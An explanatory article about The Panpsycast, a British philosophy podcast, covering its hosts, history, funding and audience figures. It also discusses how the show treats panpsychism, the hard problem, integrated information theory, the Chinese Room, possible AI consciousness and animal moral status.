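# The Panpsycast: a UK philosophy podcast and its treatment of consciousness and AI minds

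## What is The Panpsycast, who makes it and who listens?

The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast is a British podcast in which a few friends, most of whom have taught in schools, discuss philosophy with each other and with academic guests. Jack Symes, a philosopher now at Durham University, created it in 2016 with Andrew Horton and Oliver ("Olly") Marley. It covers ethics, political philosophy, existentialism, the philosophy of religion and the philosophy of mind, and is free to listen to. By the summer of 2026 it had reached Episode 163. Most episodes come out in several parts, so there are many more separate releases than numbered episodes. The Play Podcasts directory entry *The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast* listed 374 releases in May 2026, totalling about 300 hours, with a median length of 48 minutes.

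### The name and the ideas behind it

The name, pronounced "pan-sci-cast" according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Panpsycast*, is a pun on "podcast" and "panpsychism". Panpsychism is the view that consciousness, in some simple form, is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. Panpsychists usually attribute experience to the smallest constituents of matter, and need not believe that a stone has thoughts. The experience of these constituents would be far simpler than anything a human could imagine.

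Consciousness here means subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. For example, there is something it is like to be a person drinking coffee but, on most views, nothing it is like to be the cup.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Symes has little patience with it, and in *Talking about the Mind*, a 2022 interview with Richard Bright, he summed it up as "here are the physical brain states, problem solved". Functionalism is the more specific view that a mental state is defined by what it does. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the cause. This definition doesn't mention neurons, so a machine with the right organisation could be in pain too.

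Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. Most people think a dog has moral status and a vase doesn't, even though it may be wrong to smash someone else's vase. Many philosophers tie moral status to consciousness, because a being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it.

People on the show need not be panpsychists, despite its name. Symes told Bright that he is drawn to the view but would not go around calling himself a panpsychist.

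### Founding and hosts

The Panpsycast began in 2016. Its home page carries the line "Est. 02.2016", but the feed of The Panpsycast (2016) begins with an introductory Episode 0 on 1 August 2016, followed on 5 August by Episode 1, on Plato's allegory of the cave. February presumably marks the start of the project and August the first publication. (The text of Episode 0 mentions guests and helpers who arrived later, so somebody must have rewritten it.) The mistaken start date of 2017 may come from the show's output, which peaked that year at 53 releases by Play Podcasts' count.

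Symes took his first degree at the University of Liverpool from 2011 to 2014, then trained as a teacher at the University of Birmingham, where Horton and Marley also studied teaching. None of the three had made a podcast before. In an October 2018 interview for the American Philosophical Association's APA Blog, *The Panpsycast Podcast* (2018), Symes recalled that the first fifteen or so episodes had poor sound and more comedy than content. Horton doubted that they would ever reach 5,000 subscribers. Four years later, Symes told Bright that a change in the school curriculum had prompted the podcast. New specifications for religious studies, which in British schools includes ethics and the philosophy of religion, came out in 2016, and the three saw a gap for something that would help pupils and teachers. The two accounts are compatible, though the later one makes the beginnings sound more orderly.

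The line-up has since changed. Gregory Miller, who holds a doctorate, was a fourth host for a time, and Symes introduced him that way in The Philosophers' Magazine. The Panpsycast's current hosts page lists Miller among the "other contributors" and Horton, Marley and Rose de Castellane as co-hosts. De Castellane studied philosophy of mind and psychology at Glasgow and Exeter. Horton and Marley both teach religious studies in schools, and Marley heads a department.

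Symes has also become a public figure outside the podcast. His biography in the HowTheLightGetsIn festival's *I think it's ridiculous to dismiss philosophy* lists four books and a BBC New Generation Thinker prize in 2024. Durham University's *Durham philosopher brings ethical thinking on AI and democracy to global stage* (2026) reports that he chaired a panel at Davos in January 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work).

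The Panpsycast lists several hosts, but in 2026 it seems to have been largely Symes's own show. Symes, Horton and Marley appeared together in Episode 150, in December 2025, a mock contest to find the world's worst philosopher. From Episode 153, in March 2026, to *Episode 163, The Battle for Reality*, the show notes (the written introduction published with each episode) name no regular host except Symes. Horton, Marley and de Castellane may well return.

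### How an episode works

Episode 151, on Afro-Brazilian religions, is a fair example of the usual format. Its notes, which Play Podcasts reproduces, open with a creation story that begins with only air. A supreme being breathes on the air and it turns to water, air and water make mud, and a second breath brings the mud to life. The notes then identify this as a story from Candomblé, a religion that grew out of the traditions enslaved Africans carried to Brazil. They also introduce the guest, José Eduardo Porcher, a philosopher at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, and set out the questions for the conversation, including what it would mean to live in a world where gods possess human bodies and divinity has limits.

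Part I, "Candomblé", came out on 11 January 2026 and lasts 35 minutes. Part II, "Further Analysis and Discussion", came out two weeks later and lasts 34 minutes. The Panpsycast uses that second title throughout its catalogue. For example, *Episode 102, The Richard Swinburne Interview*, with the Oxford philosopher of religion, has a first part on whether there is a God and a second part of further analysis.

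The openings are clearly written to be read aloud. In the notes to Episode 150, the speaker lists the three hosts and ends with "(me) Olly Marley". Some openings place the listener in a scene. The second part of Episode 129, on existence, starts with a walk through grey winter countryside (Metacast, *The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast*, 2023). The notes also include a running joke, an apology for the large file size with a request to wait while the podcast "buffers/downloads" and then does a third thing related to the subject. For an episode on octopus minds, the third thing is "evolves consciousness".

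Episodes without a guest can discuss a classic text instead. Three parts of Episode 138, released over the winter of 2024–25, covered Plato's *Symposium*. Albert Camus's novel *The Fall* had a five-part series. Symes told Bright that it began with one part on Camus's background, followed by a dramatised retelling with sound effects and a closing analysis. He counted the series among his favourites.

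### From exam topics to live debates

On its page *The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast*, Culham St Gabriel's Trust, a charity that funds religious education, describes the early show's coverage as mainly high-school, A-level and undergraduate topics (A-levels are the exams English pupils sit at about eighteen). The makers also produced an audiobook, *Developments in Christian Thought*.

The podcast attracted well-known academics early, and by October 2018 Symes could list Daniel Dennett, Peter Singer, Galen Strawson, Steven Pinker and A. C. Grayling among past guests. Universities then began to commission series, including one in 2022 for a Liverpool project called Philosophy and the Future. The interviews also led to a set of books for Bloomsbury, starting in February 2022 with a volume on consciousness. In May 2022 the team sold tickets for an evening in Liverpool with Rowan Williams, the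 former Archbishop of Canterbury, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. The Panpsycast now lists the Royal Institution's theatre in London as the home of all its events.

The show still covers religion heavily, even though it has expanded beyond the religious studies syllabus. Judging by their titles and notes, twelve of the seventeen episodes from 147 to 163 concern God or religion. Symes had admitted to Bright in 2022 that theology was not the listeners' favourite topic.

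### What Symes says it is for

Symes told the APA Blog in 2018 that a complete newcomer to a topic should finish an episode "at the forefront of the contemporary discussion" and, more importantly, with a smile. The first aim is ambitious for a pair of half-hour instalments. He takes the second from William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, who held that one should always talk of philosophy with a smile.

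Symes fears that people will pick up philosophers' conclusions without the reasons for them, so he wants public philosophy to show people "how to do philosophy". In Plato's allegory of the cave, a prisoner escapes, sees the real world and goes back to tell the others, who would rather kill him than listen. Symes has said more than once, including in The Philosophers' Magazine, that the returning prisoner "just sucked at marketing". He thinks philosophers who can speak to the public have a moral duty to do so, and that a little showmanship does no harm as long as the arguments stay intact.

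For years the show's slogan was "informal and informative". By 2022 Symes was "reluctant to describe the podcast as 'informal'", because the word suggested something unplanned and unedited, whereas the hosts spent a lot of time on research and the editing could be intense. He told Bright he preferred "engaging and accessible". The slogan is no longer on the home page, but podcast directories were still using it in 2026.

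### How many people listen

The published audience figures do not show a trend. The oldest is probably 35,000 weekly listeners, from University of Liverpool's *35,000 weekly listeners for Philosophy Graduate podcast*, an undated notice published after Symes finished a master's degree there in 2017. In an October 2018 APA Blog interview, Symes said the podcast had over 70,000 subscribers, while the biographical note below the interview gave 75,000. For the 2022 series, University of Liverpool's *The Panpsycast Collaboration* gave over 70,000 regular listeners, while the introduction to Bright's interview, from the same year, gave over 75,000. The newest figure appears to be over 65,000 listeners, from The Panpsycast's current, undated description of itself.

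These figures measure different things, so they don't establish a trend of rapid growth up to 2018, a plateau and then a slight decline. A weekly listener plays something in a given week, while a subscriber may not have played anything since subscribing. None of the sources defines a "regular listener". All the figures come from the show itself or from people working with it or promoting its producer, and those people most likely got them from Symes.

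The only independent audience figures are from the podcast app Castbox. Its listing, *The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast*, showed 7,144 subscribers and 151,069 plays across 358 releases, or about 420 plays per release. Castbox is much smaller than Apple and Spotify, so these figures don't establish the size of the whole audience. It could plausibly be in the tens of thousands, but a more exact estimate is difficult.

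Symes is the only source on who the listeners are. In the University of Liverpool's *Jack Symes (Philosophy)*, he called most of them "non-philosophers" who are "just interested", which he regarded as the show's greatest strength.

### Who pays for it

The Panpsycast publishes a list of its grants. Culham St Gabriel's and the Westhill Endowment funded its work for schools between 2017 and 2020. Culham St Gabriel's says it gave £3,250 for 2017–18 and £10,000 for 2018–19. The University of Liverpool has supported two interview series and a theatre event. The John Templeton Foundation, an American body that funds a lot of research on religion, has supported the show since 2017 through a series of academic projects, including one on panpsychism. The list stops at 2025, but the show still credited the foundation in the notes to Episodes 152 and 161 in 2026. Listeners contribute through Patreon,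 and sponsors have included a private college, a headphone maker and a backpack brand.

### The tenth year

In March 2026 Symes announced a YouTube channel of one-to-one conversations under his own name. He released the first as Episode 153, a discussion of beauty and veganism with the philosopher Vid Simoniti. He promised that regular episodes would resume within weeks, and they did with the two-part *Episode 154, ‘African Philosophy of Religion’ with Aribiah David Attoe*. The podcast then released three more conversations from the channel, on veganism, Epicurus and what Jesus looked like. Symes was writing a travel book at the time and recorded at least one of the introductions in a campervan.

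From the end of May, the rest of the run alternated between interviews and live debates. The first debate, between the Christian apologist William Lane Craig and the atheist Alex O'Connor, is much longer than the winter's half-hour instalments, at an hour and 51 minutes according to WhichPodcast's *The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast*. In the notes to Episodes 156 and 157, Symes had also promised an "old school" episode, to be recorded at the end of May, but none of Episodes 158 to 163 matches that description.

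Episode 163 was a two-against-two debate on God at the Royal Institution. The Panpsycast (2026) released Episode 161 on 12 July, so on its usual fortnightly schedule Episode 163 would have come out around 9 August, within days of the show's tenth anniversary. In the episode's notes, Symes celebrated the anniversary and told listeners to expect "an important announcement" in two weeks. The show's own page lists no later guest episode. It is unclear what he announced, whether the show will continue, or with which of its hosts.

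## What does it tell listeners about consciousness and panpsychism?

The Panpsycast treats consciousness as an unsolved problem and panpsychism as a serious answer to it, but it has also featured some of panpsychism's best-known opponents. Transcripts are scarce, and the show notes usually give a question and the guest's position but not the argument for it, so the arguments are easier to find in the guests' writing and other appearances.

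### From exam topic to live debate

In The Panpsycast's *Episode 3, Dualism and Materialism* (2016), the three hosts, without a guest, finish discussing Plato and Aristotle on the soul. They then spend about twenty minutes on Descartes, who thought that mind and body are two different kinds of thing, and about fifteen on materialism, an older name for physicalism. Panpsychism doesn't appear in the episode's contents or reading list. In 2017, Symes brought in Gregory Miller and Thom Atkinson from the University of Liverpool for *Episode 19, Mind, Body and Consciousness*. They discussed dualism and materialism in turn, then spent about sixteen minutes on panpsychism.

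From 2018 the guests on this subject were mostly people with a theory of their own. On 22 April the podcast released an interview with Daniel Dennett, who thought the hard problem was a confusion (The Panpsycast, 2018). An interview with Hedda Hassel Mørch, a philosopher then at the University of Oslo who defends panpsychism, followed on 23 September (The Panpsycast, 2018). The notes to *Episode 47, Hedda Hassel Mørch* include the question of how "soggy grey matter" gives rise to technicolour experience. They list integrated information theory as the main subject but don't explain it.

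In early 2019, Sam Coleman asked whether a God identical with the universe could be a person. The notes to The Panpsycast's *Episode 57, Pantheism* outline his answer. He thinks the idea has serious problems if a person is an unbroken stream of consciousness. He therefore proposes a different theory of what a person is, which leaves room for such a God.

Philip Goff, the Durham philosopher who is probably panpsychism's best-known defender in Britain, discussed his book *Galileo's Error* in an interview whose first part The Panpsycast dates to 17 November 2019. David Chalmers appeared the next summer, on 19 July according to Metacast's *Episode 83, The David Chalmers Interview* (2020). The Panpsycast's notes to the same episode include the question of how billions of neurons produce a unified mind, and add that consciousness may settle whether a being "deserves our moral consideration". Patricia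 Churchland, who expects neuroscience to answer questions that philosophers have claimed for themselves, was the guest in The Panpsycast's *Episode 84, The Patricia Churchland Interview*.

Several of these conversations reappeared, heavily reworked, in the companion book *Philosophers on Consciousness*. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast* reproduces the notes for Episode 101, which accompanied the book. The notes are a passage from the book about warm sand, school gates and the loss of a parent. The passage includes the claim that physical science seems no closer to explaining where consciousness comes from, but it contains no defence of any theory.

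Rowan Williams, Anil Seth, Goff and the philosopher of perception Laura Gow took part in a live debate in Liverpool on 20 May 2022. According to The Panpsycast (2022), over three hundred people attended, some of whom had travelled thousands of miles. The panel took audience questions in the second part of *Episode 109, The Mystery of Consciousness*. The notes include the speakers' names and thanks to the sponsors, but no motion or arguments.

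By 2026 consciousness was coming up mainly in conversations about God. Episode 152, early that year, featured Goff alongside David Godman, a writer on the Hindu sage Ramana Maharshi, and Miri Albahari, a philosopher who works on Buddhist and Hindu thought. The Panpsycast welcomed Goff "for the fifth time". Episodes 69 and 109 are two of his four earlier appearances, and the notes don't list the others. He returned in June for Episode 160 and in July for a debate on God, his sixth and seventh appearances. In Episode 160 Goff defends a God of limited powers, while Symes argues that God is just the world. The episode's listed topics also include panpsychism, the problem of evil and Goff's recent mystical experience.

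### The hard problem

Chalmers contrasts the hard problem with what he calls the easy problems, which are easy only by comparison. The easy problems are about what the brain does, such as how it tells red from green or pulls a hand away from a hot pan, and scientists solve them by finding the mechanism responsible. A complete account of pulling the hand away would trace the signal from skin to spinal cord to muscle, but it would still leave open why the burn hurts.

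Outside the podcast, Chalmers (2016) describes in *Hard Problem of Consciousness* how light entering his eye leads, through the optic nerve and brain, to an action, and remarks that from the outside he looks like a robot. This description leaves out the fact that he has experiences.

Churchland thinks this proves very little. The first part of her episode is named after her 1996 paper "The Hornswoggle Problem" (to hornswoggle is to hoodwink). There she objects that Chalmers is arguing from ignorance. People once could not imagine how lifeless chemicals could make a living thing, and biology explained it anyway. Chalmers has replied, also in print, that life was always a matter of functions such as growth and reproduction, so a mechanism could explain it, whereas experience seems to be something more than a function. They disagree about whether it really is, and neither side has found an argument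 that persuades the other.

Symes gave Bright a good explanation of why philosophers divide "at the starting line". Anti-physicalists begin with experience, because it is what they are surest of, and build their picture of reality from there. Physicalists begin with the brain and treat a conviction about experience as one more thing for brain science to explain. Symes quotes "I am, therefore I think", a reversal of Descartes by Keith Frankish, a philosopher who regards consciousness as a kind of illusion.

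### The case for panpsychism

The notes to The Panpsycast's *Episode 69, ‘Galileo's Error’ with Philip Goff* begin with Galileo, who wanted science written in purely quantitative language. Colours, tastes and smells did not fit, so he left them out. Goff thinks the hard problem of consciousness began there, since nobody should expect a science that set experience aside to explain it later.

That is a diagnosis, and it doesn't yet favour panpsychism over dualism. The positive argument goes back to Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington in the 1920s, and Goff has defended it in his books. Roughly:

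1. Experience is real, and each of us knows it more directly than anything else.
2. Physics describes matter by its behaviour. Mass is how strongly a thing resists acceleration, and charge is how it attracts and repels other things.
3. A description of behaviour leaves open what the thing is that behaves in this way.
4. In one case, our own brains, we know something about this from the inside. At least part of what brain matter is, in itself, is experience.
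5. The simplest guess is that other matter is the same sort of thing, in far simpler forms.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Philip Goff*, Goff presented the first premise as a point about evidence, saying that the reality of feelings is a datum in addition to anything found in public experiments. The main attraction of panpsychism is that, if it is right, experience never has to arise from something wholly without it.

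Premise 3 is open to doubt, because some philosophers of physics think that structure and behaviour are all there is to matter. Step 5 looks even weaker, because it generalises from one known case, the brain, to everything in the universe, and brains are very unusual objects. On Mindscape's *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere*, the physicist Sean Carroll introduced Goff as perhaps the guest he disagreed with most strongly. In his own writing, Carroll raises the further objection that physics already predicts how the particles in a brain will move, so experience in the particles would add nothing to the explanation.

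Mørch's reply, according to Closer to Truth's *Mørch's Phenomenal Causal Powers Panpsychism*, is to identify experiences with certain causal powers of physical things. On this view, physics describes the pattern of an electron's behaviour, and experience produces that behaviour. This gives experience a causal role, but the drawback is that no experiment could distinguish a world with experience in its particles from a world without it.

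### How could tiny minds add up?

The strongest objection to panpsychism is the combination problem. Even if every particle in a brain has some faint experience, that doesn't explain why there is also one mind that sees the room, hears the rain and worries about the rent. William James gave the classic illustration in 1890. If twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word.

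The combination problem is a serious objection to panpsychism because it threatens to bring the hard problem back. Panpsychists complain that physicalists can't explain how neurons add up to a mind, but they then have to explain how little minds add up to a bigger one. The show's notes have a running joke about the download, and the Episode 69 version alludes to this problem by asking listeners to wait while the podcast "combines lots of little minds to form one big mind".

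Panpsychists have several replies. One is that small subjects can fuse into a single larger one under the right physical conditions, by a basic law of nature. Another treats the universe as the one fundamental subject and has to explain how it divides into people. Albahari goes further and, as Symes reported to Bright, would close the gap between mind and matter by "rejecting the existence of the physical world". In *A New Rival to Panpsychism*, Goff introduces Coleman as a "panqualityist". On this view, basic matter has qualities such as redness, but no subject experiences them until they enter a system of the right kind, so there are no tiny minds to combine.

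A more modest reply is that every theory of consciousness has a gap and panpsychism's is narrower, since getting to complex experience from simple experience looks easier than getting there from none. That seems fair, but it makes panpsychism a research programme with its central step missing. Symes counts the missing step among the view's attractions because it gives followers an interesting project.

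Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, argues that the panpsychist's account of human consciousness seems to entail several conscious subjects within each human body. If consciousness confers moral status, as many panpsychists think, we should ask how well those subjects are faring.

### Integrated information theory

Panpsychists need a rule for when parts make up a single mind. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, provides one. This helps explain why a panpsychist such as Mørch would be interested in the theory.

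Tononi starts from experience itself, which is specific (this one and no other) and unified (nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right). He infers that its physical basis must be a system whose present state depends on its past in a specific way, and whose parts do this together in a way they could not do apart. Phi (Φ) is the amount by which the whole exceeds its parts.

Two lamps are enough to show the calculation. Each can be on or off, so the pair has four possible states. The lamps are wired so that every second, each takes on the state the other just had. If lamp A is now on and lamp B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. The pair's present state therefore determines which of the four possible states it was in a second ago, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information.

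If we cut the wires and feed random signals into the loose ends, each lamp's current state depends on noise and gives no information about that lamp's state a second ago. The separate lamps carry 0 bits about their own past and the connected pair carried 2, so the pair's Φ is 2 bits in the version of the theory that Tononi and David Balduzzi published in 2008.

If each lamp instead copies only itself, the pair still carries 2 bits about its past. After the cut, each lamp carries 1 bit about its own past, so the total is still 2 bits. The cut destroys no information, so Φ is zero and the lamps are two separate systems.

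In a larger system, the theorist looks for the cut that does the least damage, because a system is only as unified as its weakest connection. Later versions of the theory use a more elaborate measure and require influence to run both ways across every cut. They also add that when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. A brain region can therefore be conscious while its individual neurons are not, and two people in conversation don't form a third mind. A system with no integration has no experience, so the theory is more selective than panpsychism usually is.

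Integrated information theory implies that ordinary digital computers are not conscious. Φ is a property of the physical machine, and the program affects it only through the states it puts the hardware in. A transistor in a processor takes signals from only a few others, and the calculation divides a chip into many small pieces with very low Φ. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch accept that this holds even for a computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain, although a functionalist would expect such a simulation to be conscious. They allow that a machine built more like a brain, with dense physical feedback, could have a high Φ.

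The weight of this verdict depends on how well Φ measures consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call thinking, would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted the result. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. That was harsh, but Aaronson's example is a good reason not to treat Φ as a working measure of consciousness.

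### Why panpsychism doesn't make a chatbot conscious

Panpsychism does not imply that a chatbot is conscious, since a whole can lack a mind even if its parts have them. Ten people in a lift are each conscious, but the group is not an eleventh conscious being. Likewise, even if the particles in a data centre have experience, we can't infer from that whether the data centre, or the program running in it, has experience too.

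The same caution applies to plants. Symes suggested to Bright that if consciousness is everywhere, "maybe plant life can experience pleasure and pain". That may be true, but panpsychism alone gives no more reason to believe it about plants than about inanimate objects such as flowerpots.

For a panpsychist, whether an AI is conscious depends on the rule for how simple experiences combine into a single mind, and panpsychists can disagree about that rule. A panpsychist who adopts integrated information theory will deny that a chatbot on ordinary hardware is conscious, while one who thinks the right functional organisation binds experiences together could accept that some future AI, and perhaps a present one, is conscious.

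Goff himself argued outside the podcast, in a 2023 article for The Conversation called *ChatGPT can't think*, that thought in the full sense requires consciousness and that systems like ChatGPT lack it. AI has become far more capable since then, but his argument did not depend on how well these systems perform.

Seth, who is not a panpsychist, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. Also outside the podcast, he argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, with a body to regulate and keep alive. A computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, and he thinks a simulated brain may likewise not be conscious. He considers consciousness unlikely on AI's current path and more plausible in systems that come to resemble living things. The notes don't include either man's recorded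 contribution to the Liverpool debate, so it is unclear whether they compared views on machines there.

### Is the show biased towards panpsychism?

There are reasons to suspect that the show favours panpsychism. Symes told Bright that he would bet on "a form of panpsychism" if forced to, and that physical science won't solve the hard problem on its own. Symes describes Goff as a mentor, and the first lecture he remembers attending was one Goff gave in 2011. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues called panpsychism Miller's "specialty" when he appeared on another philosophy podcast.

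Symes also said he has no "horse in the race" and rules out only "boring old physicalism". Yet about 52% of the professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and fewer than 8% favoured panpsychism.

The companion book is a fairer test than Symes's private opinions. He told Bright that it has two contributors who think the hard problem isn't so hard (Churchland and Massimo Pigliucci), two who regard consciousness as a trick of the brain (Frankish and Dennett) and three panpsychists (Galen Strawson, Goff and Albahari). The others mostly set out the problem. Sceptics outnumber panpsychists four to three, but three out of twelve contributors is a generous share for a minority view. The panpsychists also come last, and Symes co-wrote the final chapter with Albahari.

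The notes tend to favour the guest's view, so the host is probably not promoting a single theory. The notes for Goff end with a call to "lay the foundations for a new science", while those for Churchland say that philosophers since Plato have largely been ignorant of how the brain works.

Templeton's funding is less directly connected to the relevant episodes than the charge suggests. Episodes 152 and 161 credit the foundation's Panpsychism and Pan(en)theism Project, and Episode 57 credits an earlier project on pantheism. All three episodes are about God. The private college sponsored the Mørch episode, the backpack brand sponsored Goff's 2019 episode, and The Panpsycast thanked Liverpool's philosophy department and a Christian radio station for the live debate. The grants could still affect which subjects the show returns to, but public information wouldn't reveal this.

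Goff recommends the podcast on his website but says it is "actually nothing to do with panpsychism". That is roughly true of the whole catalogue, but the recent episodes are more one-sided. In Episode 152, Goff, Godman and Albahari disagreed deeply about God, but there was no physicalist to question whether consciousness is fundamental. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a materialist, did discuss panpsychism in Episode 162, on animal minds. The episodes with Dennett in 2018 and Churchland in 2020 are still better for a full-length challenge to the hard problem.

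## What does it say about AI, and about who or what counts morally?

Judging by its published notes, The Panpsycast has discussed animals far more than AI. No episode title in the show's recent listings, or in the older listings reproduced by My Podcast Data, mentions machine consciousness, the Chinese Room or the ethics of AI. These lists don't cover the whole catalogue, so such an episode may exist. Several episodes cover related topics, and one is billed as addressing the subject directly.

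### Where AI comes up

Episode 140 features Harry Drummond, who teaches at the University of Liverpool and works on the intersection of aesthetics with psychology and the philosophy of mind. The Panpsycast released the second half on 9 March 2025. According to the opening of its notes, that half discusses "the philosophy of aesthetics and AI". The Panpsycast also lists a forthcoming paper by Drummond, "Enactive Aesthetics: Insights Through AI".

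Everything else in the notes is about people. Drummond says we still go out to the cinema or the football, when we could watch at home, because the presence of others can strengthen an experience, redirect it, or open up one that nobody could have alone. An "enactive" account treats experience as something a creature does by engaging with its surroundings. At a comedy show, for example, one person's laughter sets off another's, which makes the first person laugh harder.

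An AI that watched a film with someone and responded to their reactions would be a good test case for this account. The machine could be real company if responsiveness is enough, but if a companion also has to enjoy the film, we would first need to know whether the machine is conscious. Enactivists often tie minds to living bodies, which counts against the machine having a mind, but the notes don't indicate Drummond's own view.

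Episode 61, from 2019, is an interview with David Pearce, a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The notes that My Podcast Data reproduces describe his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which argues that we can and will abolish suffering throughout the living world. They mention biotechnology but not AI. In his own writing, Pearce applies the combination problem to digital computers, arguing that they will never be conscious subjects, however intelligent they become, because nothing in them binds scraps of experience into one mind. It is unclear whether he raised this argument on the show.

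Episode 121, a three-part discussion of privacy from 2023, is closer to what most people mean by AI ethics. The narrator of the episode notes signs up for free and convenient services, then learns that social media companies have been selling what he shared and that strangers had planted some of his desires. The people being watched are wronged and software is at most the means, so accepting the story doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether software itself can be wronged.

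In Episode 104, part of the five-part Philosophy and the Future series made with Liverpool in 2022, Vid Simoniti argues that artworks can teach us something about politics that argument alone can't. Despite the series title, the episode's notes mention video games but not AI. The episode came out a few months before image generators reached the public and made AI art a common subject of debate.

The Panpsycast made *Episode 139, Unanswered Questions* as a stopgap after technical problems left the audio of Symes's Oxford debate with the philosopher Stephen Law unusable. The show had never missed a scheduled release in nearly nine years, so Symes and Marley answered listeners' questions and talked "on all things philosophy". That description is too broad to show whether they discussed AI.

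Episode 144 seems the most likely to discuss AI at length. In it, the biologist Richard Dawkins interviews Steven Pinker live at the Royal Institution on 3 June 2025, at an event called The Future of Humanity. According to The Panpsycast's *Episode 144, Steven Pinker x Richard Dawkins* (2025), the two "focus a lot on the past but, eventually, get on to the future". The episode notes don't mention AI.

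That September, however, Dawkins's own podcast, The Poetry of Reality, released a 97-minute conversation with Pinker, *Can We Still Be Optimistic About the Future?* (2025), whose description does list artificial intelligence. A listener writes in a Motley Fool discussion board post, *Highly intelligent AI discussion by Dawkins & Pinker*, that the pair turn to AI and read a poem at 56 minutes and 30 seconds.

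This may be the same recording, though neither podcast says so. The Royal Institution audience's questions take up 33 minutes of The Panpsycast's version. Subtracting these from 97 minutes leaves about 64 minutes of conversation, so the part on AI would come near the end, which fits the word "eventually". This guess is reasonable but too weak to support any claim about what the two men said about AI on The Panpsycast.

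Dan Williams reports in the notes to *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* that Dawkins later spent three days talking to a copy of the AI model Claude, named it "Claudia", and wrote in the online magazine UnHerd that he had told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Many people mocked him. He said this in 2026, so it doesn't show what he thought at the Royal Institution a year earlier.

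### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that good conversation isn't enough to show that something has a mind is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. None of the episode notes described above mentions it, but it challenges the computational theory of mind, according to which thinking is a kind of computation. The Poetry of Reality describes Pinker, one of the guests, as an advocate of that theory.

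Searle, who could not read Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with an English rule book. People outside post notes in Chinese through the door. He matches the characters to the rules, copies out the characters they specify and posts them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. If someone asked how to cook an aubergine, Searle could send back a good recipe without knowing that the exchange was about food. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding the conversation. He concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

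The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese, and Searle is only one component of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His critics replied that if memorising the rules created a second, Chinese-speaking mind in his head, the English-speaking Searle need not know about it.

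The critics have a point, because Searle's answer relies on what the man would notice, and he and his critics disagree about whether the man is the right one to ask. Pinker made a different reply in his 1997 book *How the Mind Works*. He thought Searle had mainly shown that we hesitate to use the word "understand" when the process is slow and strange. A rule book that could sustain a conversation would be unimaginably large, and a man leafing through it might need centuries to produce the recipe.

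Searle's conclusion is also narrower than people often suppose. He thought the brain is itself a machine, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He denied only that a program is enough by itself. Even if he was entirely right, the moral question would remain open. Understanding language is a poor test of who matters, since a mouse can be in pain without understanding Chinese or English.

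### Animals and the capacity to suffer

The show has much more material on animals. In 2026 alone, two episodes were mainly about veganism, the topic caused a heated exchange in a third, and the interview with Rowan Williams discussed the value of animal life. The hosts' interest goes back years. Symes told The Philosophers' Magazine that they had pressed the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Goldstein on animal welfare in Episode 48, an interview about the value of philosophy.

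In the notes for Episode 99, a four-part discussion of animal rights from 2021, a speaker complains that a few radicals want to ban the nation's favourite meat, which is revealed to be human in the last line of the version that My Podcast Data reproduces. The speaker argues that the meat is part of the culture, that billions enjoy it, that businesses depend on it, and that tests have shown the creatures to be inferior in intelligence and strength.

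The story reverses the roles. If these reasons wouldn't justify a stronger species eating us, they don't justify our eating cows. This is a good argument against using intelligence or strength as the test of moral status, but it doesn't provide another test. A meat-eater could drop all the speaker's reasons and say that humans count because they can reason about right and wrong. The usual objection is that babies count even though they can't reason this way.

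The story implies that anyone who thinks superior intelligence gives humans dominion over animals must also accept that a more intelligent machine would have dominion over humans. It also implies that a machine doesn't matter morally just because it is intelligent. But role reversal can't show whether a machine matters for some other reason. We can ask how we would feel in a cow's place because there is something it is like to be a cow, but we don't know whether there is something it is like to be a machine.

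The notes for Episode 67, on Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, are written as a laboratory report on Charlie Gordon, a man with a learning disability who is about to have an operation to make him more intelligent. The scientist in charge dreams of becoming one of the great names of science and writes that the experiment's success depends on Charlie's intelligence. In the novel, Charlie briefly becomes a genius and tells the scientists that he was a person before they operated on him. Most readers agree with him, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's moral status comes from their intelligence.

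Peter Singer's test is the capacity to suffer or enjoy. He took part in Episode 145, a live debate from the summer of 2025 about who, or what, counts morally. The "what" leaves room for machines, though it need not refer to them. Singer set out the test in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*:

1. A being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does the stone no harm, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked.
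2. If a being has interests, they count.
3. Similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A certain amount of pain is as bad in a pig as in a person.

The third step doesn't require equal treatment. Pigs have no interest in voting, so nobody wrongs them by keeping them off the electoral roll.

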